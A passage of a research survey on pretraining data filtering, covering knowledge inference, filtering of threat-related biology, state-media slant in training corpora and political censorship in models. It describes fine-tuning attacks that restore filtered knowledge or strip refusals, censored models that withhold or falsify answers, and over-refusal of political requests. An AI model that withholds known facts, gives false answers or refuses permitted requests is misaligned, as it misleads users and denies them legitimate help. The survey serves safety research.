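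There are two further reasons for caution. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of a related version, says that the standard version's training data include some text from after 1900, so the developer trained a separate version on stricter data. Rewards could also leak modern knowledge. If the judge is a modern language model, its own training has covered quantum theory, and by giving higher rewards to answers that sound right, it can steer the trained model towards the theory without showing it any modern text.

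Shalyt and colleagues doubt that current AI systems could pass the 1911 test. They divide discoveries in physics into solutions to known problems, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, and say that AI has contributed to the first two but not the third. They argue that current systems are good at fitting hypotheses to data and increasingly good at deducing consequences, whereas Einstein began by guessing principles. Unusual guesses are easy to produce, they say, but it is hard to choose one that deserves years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they choose, so language models have little to learn from. Training also makes models favour answers that experts already accept.

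No AI has yet made such a discovery, but this is weak evidence that none can, since capable systems are new and human physicists rarely make one either. Shalyt and colleagues recognise this, and value the 1911 test partly because it could show whether the obstacle lies in AI or in physics. Even if the argument is correct, it offers little reassurance about filtering. A person who wants a missing step in a laboratory procedure needs a solution within established biology, not a new principle of nature. According to Shalyt and colleagues, AI has been most successful at finding solutions within established science.

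### Learning to guess from facts seen once

Ordinary scientific guesses, such as which compounds of two elements are stable, fall between proving a theorem and inventing a new physics. Uzunoglu and colleagues asked what in the training data lets a model make such guesses correctly. They start from the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical result. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if many facts occur only once in a corpus, the corpus probably lacks many others.

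Kalai and Vempala had used this to explain why language models make things up. A model whose probabilities match its data must leave some probability for statements it has never seen, and they assumed that nearly all such statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume instead that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Let μ be the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, and ρ the share of the model's new statements that are not even plausible. Ignoring sampling error and any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data, the expected share *D* of its output that is both new and true satisfies

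α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ *D* ≤ βμ

Suppose μ is 0.2, ρ is 0.5, α is 0.1 and β is 0.5. Then between 1% and 10% of the model's output is new and true. Among its plausible new statements, there are between one and nine false ones for every true one.

They tested the idea on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. The models learnt from the November 2024 version of a materials database, then had to find the exact formulas of materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Each question gave the elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure that left out the composition. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once, but kept the total number of examples the same. The larger this share, the more formulas the models found. The same happened when the models had to propose changes to DNA sequences. The trend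 remained when the number of different element combinations was held fixed, but disappeared when the models trained on the same examples three or five times.

On new materials from the same database version as the training data, correct and false guesses increased together. A model that guesses at a removed fact will therefore often be wrong, and a user who cannot run the experiment may not know which of ten suggestions to trust. Models trained only on DNA sequences found far fewer materials, and examples from another science helped only when combined with examples of materials. A filter that removes all of chemistry therefore leaves a model much less to guess from than one that removes a single compound and keeps many similar ones. The exact-match test gives no credit for a different material that would have worked equally well.

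### New theorems from known mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that current systems can reach facts that their training data do not state. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by means of polynomials, such as

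*F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x*, *y* + *x*²)

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches small regions near each point. For this map, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (*x*, *y* − *x*²), reverses the map. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map whenever its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Alpöge's example has three variables. Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample of this kind by calculating the determinant and then finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which no map can undo. According to Shalyt and colleagues, mathematicians have since worked out why the example works and generalised it.

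They also cite an internal OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős expected the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface to grow only slightly faster than *n*. The disproof combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a construction in which the equations for the flow of a fluid break down after a finite time. This is weaker evidence than the Jacobian example, because their source is OpenAI and nobody can check such a proof by inserting a few numbers.

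These results go further than any vintage model's. The Jacobian counterexample followed from ordinary algebra, yet mathematicians had failed to find it for more than 80 years. Nobody knew the answer, so it could not have leaked into the training data. If a developer removed a known theorem from the training data of a system this capable, the system could plausibly prove it anyway. Filtering therefore seems a poor way to hide mathematics, or anything else that follows from published principles by calculation alone.

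The implications for other subjects are less clear. People had stated these problems precisely before an AI system worked on them, whereas a model with a gap in its knowledge of biology may not identify the question it needs to answer. Mathematicians can also recognise a correct answer without an experiment, but a model that derives ten possible laboratory procedures has no comparable way to find the one that works. And we can't tell from three successes how often the same systems fail on similar problems.

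### Planting facts to see which ones a model recovers

Vintage models are trained with too little compute to show what systems of this strength would do with a filtered corpus. Training Talkie took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter for each token. Mohri and colleagues' estimate for the largest training runs is about 25,000 times higher. Levine and colleagues plan larger models, and think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than current systems, and the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed.

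Researchers could instead add documents about an invented mineral to a modern corpus. One document would give the mass of a sample and another its volume, so a model could deduce the density. No document would state that the mineral conducts electricity, but repair manuals would warn against letting it touch bare wires. The discoverer's name would appear nowhere and would serve as a check, since no model should be able to give it. Because the mineral is fictional, no overlooked web page could reveal the answers.

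The researchers would vary the number of repair manuals from ten to 10,000 and train models of several sizes. Each model would answer with and without written reasoning. For comparison, some invented minerals would come with a plain statement that they conduct electricity, and others with neither the statement nor the manuals. The share of the knowledge that a model recovers from traces is then

(*traces only* − *neither*) / (*stated* − *neither*)

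where each term is the model's accuracy on questions about minerals of that type. If the three accuracies were 60%, 50% and 90%, the model would have recovered a quarter of what it learns from plain statements. The most useful result would be how many manuals a model needs to recover half. If that number fell steadily as models grew, filters would have to remove ever fainter hints. If it stayed in the thousands, facts with few traces would remain hidden even from large models.

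Invented facts have fewer connections to the rest of the world than real ones, so the researchers should also remove something real and harmless. They could delete every statement that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers, while keeping the prescribing guides that recommend antibiotics for ulcer patients. Older articles in the corpus would still attribute ulcers to stress and stomach acid. A model would then have to infer the cause from indirect evidence, despite many documents that state a wrong one as fact.

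A single training run could cover many conditions. Facts about thousands of invented minerals, each with a different number of traces, could be planted in one corpus without noticeably changing the rest of it. A developer already training a large model could include them at little extra cost.

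## What filtering out dangerous knowledge has achieved

A developer who filters a real subject out of a corpus doesn't know every trace of it, unlike researchers who plant facts about invented minerals. The developer can find out what the filter achieved only by training a model on the remaining text and testing it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology related to biological weapons, and others have since tried different filters and a wider range of model sizes.

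### Biology removed from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from a blocklist and a classifier. They used a language model to compile the blocklist from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology, and trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier checked only the documents that the blocklist had flagged, so it needed less than 1% of the computation used to train their model. The strong version of the filter used the blocklist alone and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

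The team trained the models only until the unfiltered one could answer about half the questions on WMDP-Bio correctly. This score is a poor measure of knowledge, because anyone who always picks the longest answer gets 46%. The team therefore made two stricter versions of the test. In one, they dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the other, they calculated the probability the model gave each answer by itself, without showing it the options together.

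The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but slightly above models whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training, so they may have kept a little knowledge or skill at guessing. They did no worse overall on tests of 53 other subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension.

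The filtered models withstood further training on threat-related biology for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had nothing to do with biological threats, quickly undid the post-training suppression but did not change the filtered models' scores. The suppressed models had evidently kept the knowledge, while the filtered ones had little of it to recover.

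The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the text originally used to train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that training on that many tokens costs less than $100. But O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text may be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

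The team also added documents with false statements about the same biology, and the models' scores often rose, although the team had expected them to fall further. The team suspects the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If so, a text can improve a model's answers on a subject without stating any of the right ones, and a filter that removes only correct dangerous facts would miss it.

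### Removing passages instead of documents

Small pieces of a subject often appear in documents about something else. OpenAI collected only English web pages to train GPT-2, but the model still learnt some French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that removes whole documents has to discard many mostly harmless pages to catch such fragments.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed the fragments themselves. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Their method had three steps:

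1. They labelled a sample of text with the help of an existing language model. They took 600 of its internal features that respond to medical content, and marked a token as medical if at least two responded unusually strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
2. They trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of these labelled tokens and ran it over the whole corpus. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.
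3. They either replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker, or left them in place but did not train the model to predict them. The second option keeps the surrounding sentences intact, but lets the model read the medical words.

They compared token filtering with document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, setting the classifiers to remove from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly, but not scores in other sciences. The filtered models sometimes answered open-ended questions with fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

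### How the effect changes with model size

Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, whether the filter removed documents or tokens. They measured the gap by how many times more computation a model needs on filtered data to predict medical text as well as a model trained on everything. Their largest models needed about 30 times more with document filtering and over 7,000 times more with token removal. If larger models were better at working out what a filter removed, the gap should have narrowed.

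A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the prediction error on medical text falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) without a filter and *C*^(−*b*) with one, where *C* is the amount of computation and *b* is smaller than *a*. The slowdown then grows in proportion to

*C*^(1 − *b*/*a*)

If *b* is half of *a*, a hundredfold increase in computation makes the slowdown ten times greater. But the filtered model's error still falls as computation increases, as long as *b* is above zero. A larger filtered model is therefore further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a smaller one is, but it makes fewer errors on medicine. If a subject becomes dangerous at a fixed level of knowledge, a large enough filtered model might still reach that level, though it would need much more computation than an unfiltered one.

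The 7,000 figure is probably rough. The largest model's training budget is only about 100 times the smallest's, so a slowdown of this size presumably comes from extending the trend line below the smallest model.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then tested how well each could rank mutations by their effect on a protein. The table shows how much the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory results improved from the smallest model to the largest.

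| Proteins tested | Improvement without a filter | Improvement with viral proteins removed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

This is a useful test of the futility argument, because viral proteins obey the same chemistry as all others. A strong learner could in principle apply what it had learnt from bacteria and animals to viruses. The models did so to some extent, since the filtered ones also improved on viral proteins. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it serves the virus. That fits the difference between facts that follow from general principles and facts that need specific evidence. When the team removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly did worse only on those families, so they seem to learn each family largely from its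 own sequences.

However, the results behind these averages varied widely by virus family. Retroviruses accounted for most of the harm to mutation predictions, and some other families showed almost none. The team also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

Neither study rules out a reversal at larger model sizes. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of U-shaped scaling, in which very capable models learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses. Their classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. When they added random errors to its decisions, the filter became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most damage. A stricter threshold helped with an imperfect classifier, but it also removed more useful text.

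### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but not what it is given later in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The team had designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that the models could find and use a stated fact. It doesn't show that they could plan laboratory work.

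Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal response to harmful text, did stop models from using the abstracts, so combining it with filtering covered more kinds of misuse than either method alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

These limits matter most for open-weight models, because developers cannot control or recall downloaded copies. In the protein experiments, further training on the removed sequences restored the lost abilities for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They found that larger models needed more text to recover, relative to their original training, while Rathi and Radford had found that they needed less. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues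 trained every model on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

Developers may be able to make it harder to teach a model what was filtered out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and periodically adjusted their parameters to make them worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

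O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the missing information, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little. This is true of looking up a fact, but a capable model could also explain a technical paper to someone who would not otherwise understand it. A filter does not prevent this if it leaves the model with enough knowledge of general science.

A company that serves a model through its own website or programming interface has more control. It can screen what the search tool returns and give only vetted laboratories access to a database of the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length in writing about a dangerous task, which gives the company's monitoring software more to detect. Filtering is therefore more useful when a company also controls access, though researchers have mostly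 studied it as a protection for open-weight models.

### What developers do

Several developers report that they filter pretraining data for dangerous content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its August 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). It reused an existing filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies could afford this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

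Anthropic has published an experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about the same four types of weapon and trained models from scratch on the rest. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The share of measured knowledge that the model kept is

(*filtered* − *chance*) / (*unfiltered* − *chance*) = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

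The filter removed a third of the dangerous knowledge that the test could detect, without significantly lowering scores on tests of general knowledge, code or prose. The unfiltered model knew little of the dangerous material, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that know it well.

The team tried several classifiers on test documents written by a language model, and one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, filtering no longer reduced harmful knowledge and instead increased it slightly. The team suspects that the test documents were too different from real web pages.

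A crude filter may remove a lot of harmless text. In O'Brien and colleagues' later training phase, their classifier confirmed only about half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged. If the classifier was right, the rest were ordinary biology or other useful text. Chen and colleagues found that chemistry and biology suffered most when they filtered too aggressively. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because harmful and harmless knowledge in these fields share words, concepts and causes. It proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the corpus with a special marker in front, so that the model can learn to recognise what it should refuse, but a model trained this way still contains the hazardous knowledge.

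Another alternative is to store the knowledge in a part of the model that a developer can remove. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method developed with AE Studio that adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology group changes, and the developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out, and the gap between models with and without the group widened as the models got larger. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model, and warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

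Some developers of biological models go further in filtering training data than makers of general chatbots. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Filtering by a list of species or protein families is easier than filtering by a definition of dangerous text.

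Other developers have not yet filtered for dangerous knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are active for each token. The company removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the corpus, but left filters for particular harms to future models. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, though four others came within about a percentage point. The median expert scored below 31% on questions from their own field.

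All 13 models scored at least 48% on this test, including GPT-OSS-120B, whose training data OpenAI had filtered. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the filter achieved without comparing the model to a version trained on unfiltered data. The filter may have targeted other material or missed many documents, or the model may have worked out answers by reasoning, which Reflection AI allowed it to do at length. Developers would need to respond differently in each case.

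Beam relies more on refusals for safety. It refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, a higher share than all but one of the other models. But anyone with the parameters can train it to stop refusing. In a small trial, ten people without scientific training used Beam to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory task, and nine scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that Beam adds no material risk, partly because comparable open models already exist. By this reasoning, one developer's filter achieves little while others release equally capable unfiltered models, so each developer has less reason to filter first.

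### Whether these results contradict convergence

Two models can represent most subjects similarly even if one lacks particular facts, so a successful filter does not refute Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. Rathi and Radford provide some evidence that this happens. They trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of filtered and unfiltered models. The classifiers for the filtered models could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as those for the unfiltered models, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But the classifiers for the filtered models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The filtered models had kept the broad medical category but lost much of the finer distinctions within it, as Koepke and colleagues would expect.

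This may overstate how much the models understood. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model may mainly be separating words it was trained on from words it was not, much as someone who has never studied Finnish can recognise a Finnish newspaper without learning anything from it.

The results are evidence against inferring that, because capable models converge, they will recover facts removed from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter kept more than nine tenths of the documents, including a lot of general science, but the models still didn't recover the removed biology. Either the remaining text didn't imply it, or the models failed to make the necessary out-of-context inferences.

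A defender of the futility argument can fairly object that all these models are weak. By the usual estimate, pretraining Beam took about 150 times as much computation as pretraining one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Those models also answered without first reasoning in writing, and current systems have made some of their most impressive deductions through such reasoning.

### A test at larger scale

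Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. The most informative experiment would train pairs of models, one filtered and one unfiltered, at several sizes up to about Beam's. Medicine would again be a safe subject to remove. Researchers would track the filtered models' absolute scores and the share of knowledge they kept, calculated the same way as for Chen and colleagues' filter. They would score questions that follow from general biology separately from questions about arbitrary details, such as drug names. They would also test each model with and without written reasoning.

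Developers would also need to know whether a model had inferred an answer or read it in a document that the filter missed. They could train additional filtered models after putting back a known amount of the removed text, such as 0.1% or 1%. If larger models recovered much more only when some text had been put back, developers would need better classifiers. If each increase in size let models recover more of the general principles, however little of the text remained, the futility argument would be right about that kind of knowledge. Models would probably not recover arbitrary details in either case.

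Training many pairs at Beam's size would be expensive. GRAM could reduce the cost, because a single run produces versions with and without a subject. But researchers would first have to check that deleting a group of neurons still matches filtering in models with more than 5 billion parameters.

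## What censored and slanted text does to a model

A filter against dangerous biology removes facts without replacing them. Political censorship usually leaves competing claims about the same event in the corpus but changes how often each one appears. Suppose 100 documents describe a protest. In 60 of them, witnesses say soldiers fired on the crowd, and the other 40 repeat an official statement that nobody was hurt. A censor then deletes 50 of the witness reports, and newspapers reprint the statement another 110 times. Witness reports now make up 10 of the 160 documents, or about 6%, down from 60%.

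A learner could still infer that the shooting happened, because the 150 denials have almost the same wording and probably come from one source, while the ten reports come from different people and contain different details. But pretraining rewards accurate prediction, and a model can also predict this corpus well by treating the denial as the usual thing to write about the protest.

### State media in training corpora

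In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for official Chinese text in CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They then searched CulturaX for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

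CulturaX had already been deduplicated, and only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Blocking a list of official websites would therefore miss most of this text.

The problem can be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, a 2026 paper that presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

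Companies rarely publish what data they train their models on, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the official articles in the models. They took 20-word phrases typical of those articles and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the corpus. The official phrases were probably in the training data, but this doesn't show how much they affected the models' answers.

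### Adding official text to a model

To test the effect on answers, the team took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained it further. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled media, and a third received Chinese web text that did not match the official articles. All versions then received the same post-training in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with that of a model given only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

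If the extra documents had no effect, each version would win about half the time. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles won almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. After training each version on 64,000 documents, the team asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on web text still answered yes, as the original model did. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

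What a model learnt last tends to influence it most, and here the official text came late in training, with no critical text to balance it. The experiment therefore shows that official text can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted commercial models' answers.

The shift was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the added documents, and carried over most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with it. If the model had relied on a single picture of China in every language, its answers should have changed about equally in all of them, so what it learnt was apparently tied in part to the language of the documents.

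### The same question in two languages

This suggests a test for commercial models. If official Chinese text has influenced them, they should give more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared the answers without knowing which language each came from. On average, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

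With a language model as the judge, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, the larger of the two. It was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap between languages was therefore wider for the more capable model in each pair, when it should have been narrower if more capable models corrected for slanted sources. But two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the more capable model in each pair was also the judge.

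To test whether Chinese text favours China simply because people often write warmly about their own country, the team extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Models gave more favourable answers about a country in its own language than in English if its press was less free. In countries with the freest press, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the local one. The pattern held when the team replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language. The team later found it again with GPT-5.5, according to its summary in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

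This evidence is correlational, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. The team accepts that none of its studies is decisive alone, but argues that state influence on training data best explains the combined results.

A model that describes a government critically in English and favourably in Chinese has evidently learnt the critical account. It has also learnt what people tend to write in each language, and its answer depends on the language the user chooses.

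### Models from different countries

Models from different developers also give different political answers. Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had a range of models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then compared the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements differed between models from different regions, and between languages within the same model. American models differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models for international users differed from those for domestic users. But comparing finished models cannot show whether such differences come from the choice of training text or from post-training.

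Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried to separate these causes. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10%, 32%, 36% and 60% of the time. None of the other five refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Decades of censorship have left Chinese websites with little text about protests and dissidents, but this is probably not the main cause of the refusals. If it were, Chinese models should refuse far less often in English. They did refuse less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and other models. A general lack of ability doesn't explain the refusals either, because Chinese and other models were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions.

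Pan and Xu think regulation is an important factor. Since August 2023, China has required developers to restrict political content. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before then, had the lowest refusal rate of the four. However, the study is observational, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain this.

Language mattered much more in Waight and colleagues' results than in Pan and Xu's, probably because the two studies measured different things. Developers usually teach refusals in post-training and can do so for every language at once. The tone of an answer depends more on the text the model learnt the subject from, although developers can tune tone too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's bias towards Beijing's position on Taiwan was stronger in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what one would expect from the training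 text alone. The paper suggests that this could be the result of deliberate tuning for foreign readers, but calls the explanation speculative.

American models also refuse some political requests. Osmonbekov (2026), in a Fortune article on how Chinese censorship affects American AI models, describes a test of ten models, most of them American, by Meta's independent Oversight Board. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism when the requests were about countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% when they were about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump, although the requests came from Australia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

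### Missing and withheld knowledge

In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. That answer alone does not show whether the model never learnt who he was or its developers trained it not to say. Even an apparent refusal can reflect a real lack of knowledge. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some models replied that they did not know the politician they were asked about.

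To tell the two apart, researchers change how they question or train a model without giving it any information about the censored subject:

| Test | If the knowledge is withheld | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times | Correct answers appear now and then | Only lucky guesses are correct |
| Compare the written reasoning with the answer | The fact may appear only in the reasoning | The fact appears in neither |
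| Ask the model whether its own answer was true | It often recognises false answers | It can only guess |
| Train it further on honest answers about other subjects | Correct answers become more common | Little changes |

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) applied several such tests to two of the Chinese Qwen3 models. They asked 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones. Further training on general honesty was among the methods that most reliably produced more truthful answers, though no method removed all the falsehoods. The models could also identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could.

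*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar evidence in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In 11.1% of valid answers, the keywords for the subject appeared in the model's reasoning but none of them appeared in the answer.

Specific details are better evidence that a model is withholding knowledge than general criticism is. A model might guess that critics accuse a government of repression, but it could hardly guess that people associate the Tiananmen protests with a photograph of one man facing a column of tanks.

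These models evidently learnt a good deal that they leave out of their answers, but the results do not show how much they never learnt. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully, which excludes facts missing from its training.

### Correcting the corpus

Some developers curate political text to make a model more accurate. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian-language pages on certain subjects tend to give a single official view because the law suppresses other views. The filter can lower the share of official claims, but it can't restore the articles the law kept people from publishing.

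Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, wrote in June 2025 that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. His reason, which Ngo (2025) quotes in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge*, was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that he also asked X users for "divisive facts", meaning politically incorrect but true statements.

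A model used to correct a corpus by rewriting it would itself have learnt from the uncorrected text. Suppose it judges 1,000 disputed claims and gets 900 right. If it rewrites every document to match its verdicts, the next model will learn those 900 truths more reliably. But the rewriting will also remove the truth about the other 100 claims, which the original corpus contained alongside the errors, so a later model will have no disagreement from which to notice the mistakes.

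The visible result so far is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The European Digital Media Observatory says Grok writes the articles and users cannot edit them. The British magazine Prospect describes Grokipedia as an offshoot of Wikipedia, and says Grok also depends heavily on Wikipedia for training data. It is unclear whether xAI has trained a model on a rewritten corpus, so nobody can yet judge the proposal by its effects. Musk had previously used a more direct method, manipulating Grok's responses case by case, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Columbia Journalism Review.

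### Which facts survive

Chinese models know about the Tiananmen protests despite strict censorship, which a defender of convergence can cite in support. This is good evidence that political control of a model's answers need not remove what it has learnt, but weaker evidence that models can reconstruct censored facts, because the training data probably included foreign pages that described the protests in full.

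Critics can cite experiments in which models' answers shifted with the mix of sources, even when the models had learnt both sides. But most of these experiments measured how favourable an answer was, and a favourable answer can omit damaging facts without stating anything false.

The defender's view fits events that many independent witnesses recorded, especially in several languages. It may also fit lies that conflict with other records. If a government falsely reports a record harvest, a capable learner might doubt the report because grain imports doubled and letters from the countryside mention hunger. The critics' view fits events that left few traces outside a controlled press. If censors delete every post about a strike at a provincial factory, and no foreign newspaper covers it, a model has little evidence that it happened.

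The critics' view also fits judgements that facts alone do not settle. Two models could agree on how China chooses its leaders and still disagree about whether to call the country a democracy, because official Chinese sources use the word differently from most foreign ones. A model could not work out which usage to adopt by learning more about Chinese institutions.

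## Whether training data shape behaviour when the facts are shared

Facts about Chinese institutions don't determine what a model should call them or what it should do with its knowledge. Two models that both know how often a drug causes nausea may still differ in whether they warn a patient about it.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act, because a person must also want something. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim about machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Both claims are about what is possible, so capable models could still end up with similar goals in practice.

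With language models, there is also a more specific reason to expect differences. When a developer tells a pretrained model that it is an AI assistant, the model has to predict how such an assistant would act, and much of its evidence is what people have written about AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that records of real chatbots mostly show good behaviour, while discussions of future, more powerful systems focus on how they might turn against people.

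### Text about AI left in, taken out or added

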